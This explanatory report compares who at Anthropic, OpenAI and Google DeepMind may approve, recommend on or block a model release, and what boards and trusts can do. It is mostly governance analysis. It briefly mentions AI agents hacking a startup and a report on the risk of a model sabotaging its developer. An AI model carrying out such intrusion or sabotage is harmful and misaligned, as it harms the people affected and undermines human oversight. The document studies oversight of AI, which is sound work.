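# The formal authority of safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

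## What formal authority is and which bodies hold it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the large AI models behind the assistants Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Each company employs safety staff, whose main work is to assess or reduce the harm its models could do. For example, they test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and design safeguards against such uses. Their formal authority is what the company's policies, charter and contracts, and the law, entitle them to do about a model they think is unsafe. Board members and outside trustees may also hold rights over safety, but they are not safety staff, and employees do not inherit their rights.

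All three companies have published rules on how they judge dangerous models. Anthropic draws particular interest because of its origins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), traced the founding to his view that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. That view may have led to rights for the safety staff, or mainly to an outlook they share with their managers, which are two different kinds of authority.

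### Formal and real authority

In this report, formal authority is a right, written into a policy, charter, contract or law, to make, approve, block or review a decision. Real authority is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the written right. The distinction comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which defines formal authority more narrowly, as the right to decide, but also includes rights based on custom. This report counts only written rights because outsiders can hardly check an unwritten custom. In the paper's opening example, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

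Expertise and influence are also distinct from formal authority. A virologist on a safety team may know better than anyone else at the company what a model could do in the wrong hands, and a respected researcher may be able to change the chief executive's mind, but this doesn't give either of them the right to stop anything. They may still have real authority, and Aghion and Tirole use a model to explain how people acquire it.

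A superior holds the right to decide, and a subordinate looks for projects to propose. The superior finds out which projects are any good with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*, and each must spend effort to raise the odds. An informed superior picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If she is uninformed and he is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, since a blind choice of her own would probably turn out worse. His favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* (above 0 and at most 1) measures how far their aims agree. With *g(E)* as the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

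*EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)*

The middle term, *(1 − E)e*, represents the subordinate's real authority. It is the probability that he settles the matter without any right to do so. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, figures chosen only for illustration, he settles 72 percent of decisions and she settles 20 percent. In the remaining 8 percent, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

In this model, the more a superior investigates, the less reason her subordinate has to do so. He works until the marginal cost of his effort equals *(1 − E)b*, where *E* measures her investigation and *b* is his private benefit from getting his way. If she gives him the right to decide, he investigates more because she can no longer overrule him, but she loses control. Applied to safety staff, this would mean that a right to decide also gives them a stronger reason to investigate than a right to advise does. The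 argument is theoretical; Aghion and Tirole thought the model's predictions realistic but left conclusive evidence to later studies.

The model fits an AI company imperfectly because safety staff seldom propose the project. Developers propose a release, safety staff assess it, and an executive hears both. Superior knowledge can therefore give real authority to the developers as easily as to the safety staff. Knowledge is also not enough by itself, because in the model a superior defers to a subordinate only while their aims do not conflict too badly. Safety staff whose executives share their worries could have a great deal of real authority without any written right. The written right becomes useful when their aims diverge, for example when a delay becomes expensive. This matters particularly for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026. ABC News (2026),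 in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, expected the new pressure for profit to test the company's founding commitment.

Time pressure also gives more influence to whoever writes a proposal. Aghion and Tirole considered a case in which the superior can start investigating only once the proposal arrives, while the product's useful life is already running down. The shorter that life, the less thoroughly she checks the proposal and the more likely she is to approve it. The same effect presumably occurs in AI development, where a rival or successor may overtake a new model within months.

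### A ladder of decision rights

There are several steps between having no say in a decision and having the only say. The table lists six, from weakest to strongest, with invented but ordinary examples involving a bank's risk officer and an aircraft maker's safety engineer.

| Right | What the holder may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Learn of the decision | The risk officer receives a copy of every large loan after the lending desk has signed it |
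| To advise | Offer a view, which nobody has to wait for | The safety engineer comments on a new door latch while the designers carry on |
| To recommend | Give a view that the decision-maker must hear first and may reject | The credit committee must read the risk officer's verdict before it votes, and may lend anyway |
| To co-approve | Withhold one of several required approvals | A loan above a set size needs the signatures of both the head of lending and the risk officer |
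| To veto | Stop what would otherwise go ahead | The assembly line runs unless the safety engineer orders a halt |
| To decide | Settle the matter alone | The safety engineer alone determines whether a test aircraft flies today |

The most important distinction is between the right to recommend and the right to sign off. A body with a recommendation right must be heard before a decision, but someone else makes the decision and may reject the advice. If a body has a sign-off right, the decision cannot go ahead until that body also approves it. Corporate safety documents often use terms such as "oversee", "work closely with" and "partner with", which don't correspond to a particular level of authority, so a reader has to look for the sentence that states what happens when the safety body says no.

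On paper, co-approval and a veto are equally effective ways to block a decision, but they differ in what happens if the holder does not act. A loan that needs two signatures isn't made while the risk officer is on holiday, whereas an assembly line that a safety engineer has the power to stop keeps running while the engineer is away. A veto covers more, because its holder can block things that nobody submitted for approval, but only if they find out in time.

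A right to withhold approval before a model's release is stronger than a right to pull the model afterward, even when the same person holds both. Aghion and Tirole compared prior approval with an arrangement in which a subordinate acts first and a superior may reverse the decision later at a cost *c*. Under the second arrangement, the superior steps in only when the gain from reversal exceeds *c*, so she lets stand some choices she would have refused beforehand. Withdrawing a released model carries such a cost because it breaks the products that customers have built on it and gives up revenue.

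How much caution an extra signature adds depends on how the superiors share authority. Aghion and Tirole noted that when several superiors with different aims hold vetoes, it may be more likely that one of them refuses, and each may have more reason to look into the matter herself. In more collegial arrangements, the subordinate may be able to play them off against each other and get his way.

### The three companies and their safety frameworks

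Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale. A PBC is a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose along with its shareholders' returns. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the revised prospectus lists three things to balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its specific public benefit purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of outside trustees, can elect and remove a majority of the board.

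OpenAI is a company under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees OpenAI's safety decisions. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so its chain of command ends at Alphabet's board, which is also responsible for search, advertising and cloud computing.

None of these legal forms gives an employee a right over a model. A trust that elects directors, or a foundation that oversees a company, acts at board level. The authority of safety staff depends mostly on the company's safety framework, its published rules for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding what to do about them.

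Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The version in force from 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), responsible for carrying out the policy. The RSO and the chief executive both approve the company's periodic Risk Reports on its models, which puts the RSO at the co-approval level of the ladder.

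OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to track AI capabilities that could bring new risks of severe harm and to prepare safeguards against them. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a team of safety leaders from across the company, has the right to make recommendations. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group reviews the safeguards and may recommend approval, further testing or stronger protection, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

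Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) sets out how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and protects against them. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes two internal councils that work alongside the FSF. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks) and recommends safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI Principles, which are separate from the FSF, and advises the research and product teams. In this description, both councils advise or recommend, and neither is given the power to block work.

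A body with "safety" in its name isn't necessarily made up of safety staff, either. In April 2025, one of the two chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council was Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, whose job is to run the company. Safety staff hold such a council's rights only to the extent that they sit on it and determine its decisions.

The source of a right also affects how long it lasts. Anthropic calls its policy a voluntary framework, and it issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. If a right rests only on such a document, the company can remove it by rewriting the document. Laws have begun to change this. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But a law that requires a company to have a framework does not necessarily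 require it to give its safety staff a veto.

### Five things to compare

The authority of safety staff has five parts that an outsider can look for: who approves a release, which named officers are responsible for safety, whom the safety teams report to, how much staff and computing power they get, and how staff escalate concerns. A company can provide any one of these without the others.

Someone with the right to sign off on releases may have nobody to run independent tests. She must then rely on the developers' results and, like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, approves whatever she is sent. Conversely, a company could have a large, well-funded safety research group with no say in any release. It could also name a safety officer, so that everyone knows whom to hold responsible, but leave the decisions to somebody else.

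A reporting line is the chain of managers above a person or team, who set its budget, pay and priorities. It can affect how people use any of these forms of authority. An aircraft safety engineer whose bonus depends on the head of production will probably use a written veto less than one who has the same veto but reports to the chief executive. An escalation route is a set path for taking a concern past one's own manager, to the board or outside the company. It can give even the most junior employee a hearing, but the board may still take no action.

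Anthropic's policy assigns several of these parts of formal authority to one person, the RSO. The RSO's listed duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, overseeing the allocation of sufficient resources to the policy, and receiving reports of violations. The policy does not specify what level of resources is sufficient or which manager the RSO reports to.

Published rules seldom show how the rights they grant are used. Aghion and Tirole suggested several ways to measure real authority, including questionnaires, asking whom past decisions benefited, and counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. They warned that the count misleads, because people hold back projects that they expect to fail. Counting refusals has the same problem. If a safety officer has never refused a release, her right may have no practical force, or it may be so effective that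 nobody brings her a doubtful model. Companies rarely publish enough to tell the two apart. In a partial exception, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and found four places where it had not fully complied. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), one round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, the company had replaced some specified test tasks without first amending the policy, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one domain had not been designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. Its response to three of the four included rewording the policy, and the three-month interval became six months. The account omits who noticed the lapses and whether anyone with a right to object had used it.

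## Who signs off on a model release

Before a company releases a powerful model, it has to judge whether the model is dangerous enough for the strict rules in its safety framework to apply, and whether the model's safeguards are good enough. The first judgement can matter more, because a model that falls below the threshold never faces the stricter test of its safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give these judgements to different people, only some of whom are safety staff.

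### Anthropic's two signatures

Under version 3.4 of the RSP, approval applies mainly to the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Its experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then review it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the RSO, who together make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that follow from it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the LTBT. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little risk because other companies' models already pose it.

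The experts and their critics may make recommendations. Their work must reach the two people who decide, but those two may disagree with all of it, and the policy does not require them to answer objections.

The RSO's authority is less clear, because the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive. Neither has a casting vote, and no clause refers the dispute to the board. The wording suggests that both must agree. In marginal-risk cases, the policy requires approval by the board and the trust "rather than just the CEO and RSO", which implies that both must normally approve. The policy also gives approval decisions to the chief executive *and* the RSO, but uses "or" where one party's judgment is enough, as when a Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if the RSO, the chief executive, the board *or* the trust judges it to be.

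The RSO's separate duty to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions would be pointless if the RSO could never refuse. But the policy does not explicitly require a release to wait for the RSO, or define which decisions are relevant. The RSO has some say in settling both points, because another listed duty is to make judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy, so a chief executive who claimed that a launch fell outside the clause would be disputing the RSO's interpretation.

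The RSO's right is therefore best described as co-approval, though it is unclear what happens in a deadlock. It falls short of a veto in the sense used on the ladder, because no clause lets the RSO order a halt to a training run or withdraw a model if nobody has submitted it for approval.

Outsiders can comment but do not sign off. Anthropic must obtain an external review when the trust asks for one, or when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The reviewers get the report within a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive and the RSO have already approved the report by then, so the criticism may appear about five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to complete these reviews before the board and the trust consider the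 report, but it does not yet require this.

Anthropic may be close to that threshold or already past it. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written item based on a Financial Times report, stated in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, and linked this to criticism of the race toward AI that can build itself. The item is weak evidence about which part was activated. Amodei also reported that month that independent evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic, under a plan to give them access similar to an employee's. Such access would let them see more, but would not by itself let them stop a release.

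### A launch between Risk Reports

Each Anthropic Risk Report covers the models already on public release at a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication, so the two signatories sign after those models have launched. They can also rule on future plans described in the report. But Anthropic does not issue a report with each new model, so it may easily release a model that the last report did not discuss.

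A model could be on sale for nearly seven months before a Risk Report had to include it. Suppose that Anthropic releases a model on 3 August, then publishes a report on 1 September with a coverage date of 2 August. That report would not have to cover the model, and the next one could be published as late as 1 March.

Other documents fill part of this gap. A system card, which describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, normally accompanies a release. Anthropic must also publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. For a model that only its own staff use, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research. But the policy applies the procedure of drafting, criticism and joint approval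 to Risk Reports, not to these separate analyses.

For an ordinary launch, the only remaining provision is one line in the RSO's list of duties, which requires the RSO to approve relevant deployment decisions. It doesn't mention the chief executive, whose authority over a launch comes from running the company.

Anthropic does have ways to check decisions afterward. In each Risk Report, it must revisit any decisions made since the previous report to use certain powerful models inside the company, and discuss whether those decisions still look reasonable. About once a year, a third party also reviews whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could presumably discover a missing approval, but judging whether an approval was wise is outside its remit.

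The policy also leaves Anthropic to judge whether a new model is "significantly more capable" or has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Because of that doubt, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

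The company revised the threshold again in April and July. In the July version, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The alternative test is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which broadly means that its pace doubles, that automated research could plausibly explain the doubling, and that the doubling seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic conceded that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". No laboratory test can settle a question like that, so the result depends heavily on who judges it. The RSO's power to interpret the policy may matter as much here as the power to approve.

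### The question that the RSO answers

The chief executive and the RSO also signed off under the previous policy, but on different questions. In version 2.2, effective May 2025, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. To carry out that commitment, it assessed in a Capability Report whether a model had reached a danger threshold, and in a Safeguards Report whether the protections met the standard for that threshold. The chief executive and the RSO made the final determination on each, and they had to share a decision to proceed with the board and the trust before going ahead. Under version 3.4, they share their decision promptly after approving the Risk Report.

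An RSO who objected to a release had a stronger argument under the older arrangement, because the policy itself ruled out a release if the safeguards fell short of the standard. GovAI notes that the original version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since the rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic has to explain in a Risk Report whether a model's benefits justify its risks. An RSO who opposes a release now has to persuade others that they don't, often without a rule that settles the question.

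Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful company stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument about company policy, but it is less reassuring to the person who has to sign off on a release, because an impatient executive would also say that rivals will release a model anyway. The requirement for board and trust approval in marginal-risk cases addresses that danger, but only if someone acknowledges that the case for release relies heavily on this argument.

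The newer policy does give the RSO more latitude. The RSO can refuse a release before a model reaches a threshold, and Anthropic added wording in April 2026 to confirm that it may pause development or deployment in cases its specific commitments do not cover. The policy also keeps some firm promises. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic undertakes to keep its existing protections or better ones, including filters at least as robust as its first generation. For automated AI research, it lists several measures it will take but declines to guarantee a level of safety. It commits to delay until it meets a standard only if it clearly leads its competitors or if they all have strong protections of their own. The RSO would find it much easier to hold the company to the promise about weapons.

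### OpenAI's advisory group and its chief executive

OpenAI's procedure starts with automated tests, which the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires for every covered model before deployment. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The SAG then either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper research, such as trials with human experts.

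The framework sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model with "High" capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with "Critical" capability could open a new route to such harm that has no ready precedent.

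Once a model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report listing the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The SAG may then recommend deployment, request further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a different form of release. Under the framework, the SAG should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing risk. Many models can reuse safeguards from earlier releases, so OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new ones.

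All the recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B of the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. This one person may approve or reject the recommendations, and decides whether to launch and whether to accept any remaining risk.

The same appendix makes the SAG dependent on the person it advises. Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. A chief executive who found the group too cautious could therefore replace its members when their terms ended. No clause protects a member who keeps objecting, though the appointees may well be independent-minded.

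Leadership may also decide without the SAG's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot block a decision by withholding or delaying its advice. The SAG is responsible for reviewing every covered deployment, but it has slightly less than a full recommendation right because the chief executive need not wait for its advice.

The SAG has more power earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It makes the final determination when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model, and it can call for deeper tests. These powers determine which models face the stricter rules and what evidence reaches the chief executive. The general clause about deciding without the SAG makes it unclear whether Leadership could make these decisions itself.

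Under the framework's appendix, OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including on remaining risk, so it can reject the SAG's assessment and conclude that a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does say that a High model "must" have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and the SAG is responsible for assessing them, but the appendix suggests that a negative finding from the group isn't binding. Overruling the SAG would still leave a record, because OpenAI has to document the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may request a summary, subject to limits on sensitive information, and the company undertakes to publish its reasons for major deployments. The board may reverse leadership's decision, but that power belongs to directors, not safety staff.

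### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the decision to Astra, a model that had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was strengthening its monitoring, introducing safeguards earlier in development and applying tougher ones when it scaled up the later stages of training. These changes raise the standard a model has to meet, but they do not address who may refuse a release.

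OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by mid-November, so the 2025 rules are still the best guide to decision rights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical threshold, linked to the company's 2025 announcement of the framework. The 2025 text specifies no safeguards for a Critical model and instead requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified some. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The text also has no special rule on who decides whether a newly written standard is good enough, so presumably the SAG advises and the chief executive decides, as usual.

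OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, does not replace these rules. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the new document explains how its practices meet Californian and European law.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes more checkpoints than the 2025 rules. The process it describes has three stages: research in isolated computing environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. OpenAI says it has also introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

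An earlier checkpoint lets safety staff object before the company has announced a product or promised it to customers. But the wording does not make clear whether the model must pass a required review or only undergo one. OpenAI adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. That wording does not guarantee the SAG a hearing at every stage, let alone a power to refuse.

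Statements by managers suggest that the new requirements stop work. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in August that people could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the company's new expectations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This is evidence that someone at OpenAI has the authority to stop work, but it does not establish that safety staff have a sign-off right, because executives who impose such a requirement can usually lift it unless a rule prevents it.

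### Google DeepMind's unnamed approver

Google DeepMind makes release depend on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Under the February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), the process began when tests indicated that a model was approaching a Critical Capability Level, a threshold at which it could cause severe harm without extra protection. Staff then prepared a response plan, developed safeguards and wrote the safety case. The model could go on general release only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate for every level the model had reached.

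This is a sign-off right, and in one respect it is clearer than the RSO's, because the clause explicitly requires release to wait. But it does not identify the approver. The governance section listed the AGI Safety Council, the RSC and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of bodies that could review and approve a response plan. It joined them with "and/or", so approval from one might be enough, or all might be necessary. The framework did not specify who chose the body for a particular model. If executives make that choice, they could influence the result by sending the case to a more sympathetic group.

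Dragan and colleagues described the two DeepMind councils only as advisers, but the Frontier Safety Framework of the same year listed both as possible approvers. Both accounts can be true if the councils advise on most projects and decide on approval only when a model triggers the framework.

The list includes the Trust and Compliance Council, which is part of Google but outside DeepMind, so approval could come from above the unit that employs the safety researchers. Even approval by the RSC would not necessarily be approval by safety staff, since DeepMind's chief operating officer co-chaired the RSC in 2025. These clauses give a researcher who writes a convincing criticism of a safety case no individual right comparable to the RSO's.

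The approval clause also applied to general availability, so a trial with a few selected customers could come before approval. A September 2025 revision extended safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reached certain levels of ability in AI research. Google DeepMind has since moved to version 3.1, and the conclusions here apply to it only if it keeps the approval clause and still doesn't name the approver.

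### One disputed release under three sets of rules

Suppose each company has built a model that can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree produce a known biological weapon. Each company has filters to block dangerous requests, but its testers keep finding ways around them. At each company, a senior safety lead concludes the safeguards are inadequate, but the chief executive thinks the remaining risk is small and wants to release the model next week.

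At Anthropic, the outcome depends on whether the safety lead is the RSO. If she is, she can decline to approve the deployment. She can also cite the written promise to keep filters for such models at least as robust as the first generation. The chief executive could improve the filters, limit the release or try to persuade her. He could argue that the policy does not require her approval for this launch, though she is responsible for interpreting it. He could not rewrite the policy alone, because under its terms he and the RSO propose changes and the board approves them. He might try to appoint a different RSO, and the policy has no clause on appointment or dismissal that would stop him. On the most natural reading of the policy, the release waits as long as she holds the post and refuses to approve it.

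If the safety lead is not the RSO but, for example, the head of the team that built the filters, she has much less power. In the Risk Report procedure, her criticism would reach the chief executive and the RSO, and later the board and the trust. But the chief executive and the RSO could still agree to release the model over her objection. If the launch fell between Risk Reports, the formal round of criticism might not take place before the launch, and she would then need to convince the RSO directly.

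The chief executive might also say that competitors already sell models with the same ability. If Anthropic judged the risk across the industry to be high and this comparison played a major role in its case, the Risk Report would need explicit approval from the board and the trust. But the policy requires this approval for the report, not for each release, which would again create a difficulty for a launch between reports.

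If OpenAI's safety lead chairs the SAG and a model has High biological capability, she can decide the group's position, find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend that the company fix the filters or offer the model only to vetted laboratories. The chief executive can reject the recommendation, accept the remaining risk and launch the model. The framework allows him to decide without waiting for her finding. If she were an ordinary member of the group, the chair could also choose a different recommendation before the matter reached the chief executive.

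Her objection would still put the group's reasoning on file, allow other employees to ask for a summary, and require the chief executive to defend the claim that the safeguards were sufficient. The board could reverse his decision if it disagreed. Under the process that OpenAI described in November 2026, the model would also need a safety review before it left the company, but that description does not establish that the safety lead could make the model fail that review.

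At Google DeepMind, under the 2025 rules, the safety lead would argue that the safety case was inadequate. The release would have to wait for the governance body's decision, even if the chief executive wanted to proceed. The framework would not allow general release if the body agreed with her, but her objection would not prevent the launch if the body found the safety case adequate. Her formal influence would depend on whether she had a seat on the body and how it made decisions, and the framework specified neither.

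An objection thus stops a release at Anthropic if the RSO raises it. At OpenAI it goes to the chief executive as advice, and at Google DeepMind a committee considers it. The table shows where the main actors stand on the ladder according to these texts, with a later reversal by a board counted as a veto.

| Right | Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Google DeepMind, 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
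| Recommend | Experts who draft the Risk Report, colleagues who criticise it, and external reviewers | The SAG, though the chief executive may decide without it | The AGI Safety Council and the RSC in their advisory work |
| Co-approve | The chief executive and the RSO; also the board and the LTBT when marginal risk plays a major role | Nobody | Possibly more than one council, because the text says "and/or" |
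| Veto | Nobody has a separate power to halt a release | The board, by reversing a decision | The framework names no holder |
| Decide | The chief executive and the RSO together, with no rule for deadlock | The chief executive or a designee | An unnamed governance body decides whether the safety case is adequate for general release |

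## Boards, trustees and the power to change the safety rules

A safety lead who loses an argument with the chief executive may still get help from people who can overrule the chief executive. At Anthropic, these are the board and, behind it, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, they are the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and at Google DeepMind, they are the managers and directors of Google and Alphabet. They can help only if they hear of the dispute in time and have a right that covers the model in question. Some of them also decide whether to amend the documents that give safety staff their rights.

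### Anthropic's trust and the seventh director

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought its legal form, a public benefit corporation, did too little. When it described the trust, Anthropic explained that directors of such a corporation are allowed to weigh the public interest against profit, but the public cannot hold them to account if they don't.

The trust's main power comes from a special class of shares, Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which these shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. According to the filings for Anthropic's share sale, the trust holds a single Class T share, which earns no money, cannot be sold, and lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board's directors.

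That majority depends on a director the trust cannot choose alone. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's summary of the filings, the trust elects three directors by itself and other shareholders elect three, with the founders holding most of those shareholder votes. The trust nominates a seventh director, who can break ties, but appointing or removing this person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. If the seventh director sided with management in a dispute over a model, the trustees could not replace that director without the committee's agreement.

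The summary is second-hand, but other reporting supports the point about the committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published in The Standard in October 2026, reported that Anthropic was using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. She is one of the seven co-founders and the chief executive's sister. Through a separate company, the co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Financial Express notes that each continuing founder has one vote on how to cast them.

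The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to act through the directors they elect. This route is probably too slow for a safety lead trying to stop a launch next week. The trustees' power may still have some effect without being used, since a director they can remove has a reason to listen to them. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor cited by HeadTopics, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point.

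The trust is meant to have five members. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, and the other trustees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law, governance and international affairs. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, it said that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company and that trustees have no financial stake in it. Trustees therefore lose no money if a release is late, and they are more independent of the chief executive than the members of OpenAI's SAG, whom OpenAI's chief executive or his designee appoints.

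Employees other than the founders are due to get votes on limited matters through another class of shares, Class E. These votes would belong to employees in general, so they would add nothing to the formal authority of safety staff.

### What the trust may do about a model

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's trust normally learns of a Risk Report only after it has been approved. But if a report relies on marginal risk analysis while industry-wide risk is high, the board and the trust must approve it too. Such a report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to alert the public and press for regulation.

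This gives the trustees a right to refuse, but no clause lets them decide that the right applies. If they suspected that the executives had relied on competitors' behaviour without admitting it, they could only argue that this had happened. By contrast, they can decide for themselves that a report is significantly redacted.

The trustees gained more control over outside reviews in April 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) only required the company to consult the board and the trust when it chose reviewers. Since version 3.2, the trust has had to approve the choice. The trust can also request a public or private review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic has to brief it regularly on new models, test results and safeguards.

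The right to request a review is probably the trust's most useful power for safety staff. The trustees are part-time outsiders briefed by the company they are supposed to check, which puts them in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior. An outside reviewer sees the report with only legally necessary redactions and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. A safety lead who has failed to convince the executives could try to convince the trustees that her criticism deserves an outside review. The reviewer couldn't stop a release, but the trustees would no longer depend on the executives' account of the dispute.

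METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what such an opinion might contain. Anthropic published the report in August. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, received a private version of it and extensive other non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. METR published its review on 5 November, at least nine weeks after the report. The review was part of a broader study of how AI speeds up AI research, so it is not evidence that the trust had used its new power.

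Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written partly by a bot, cites the amended prospectus, in which Anthropic based the finding on its general pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not on the models it already had. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

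This distinction affects who can insist on a review. Outside review of a significantly redacted Risk Report is compulsory only if a *model* it covers has crossed the threshold. If the company as a whole has met the threshold but no existing model has, executives could argue that the review is not due yet. The trust could still request one, because its right to do so does not depend on any threshold.

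Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The safety policy gives approval rights to the whole board, so it does not entitle these two directors to block a model by themselves.

### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI's SSC has more direct power over releases. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member, and re-formed it without him that September. The four members it announced were Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who became chair; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI said that its executives would brief the committee on safety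 tests of major models, and that the committee could delay a release until they had addressed its concerns.

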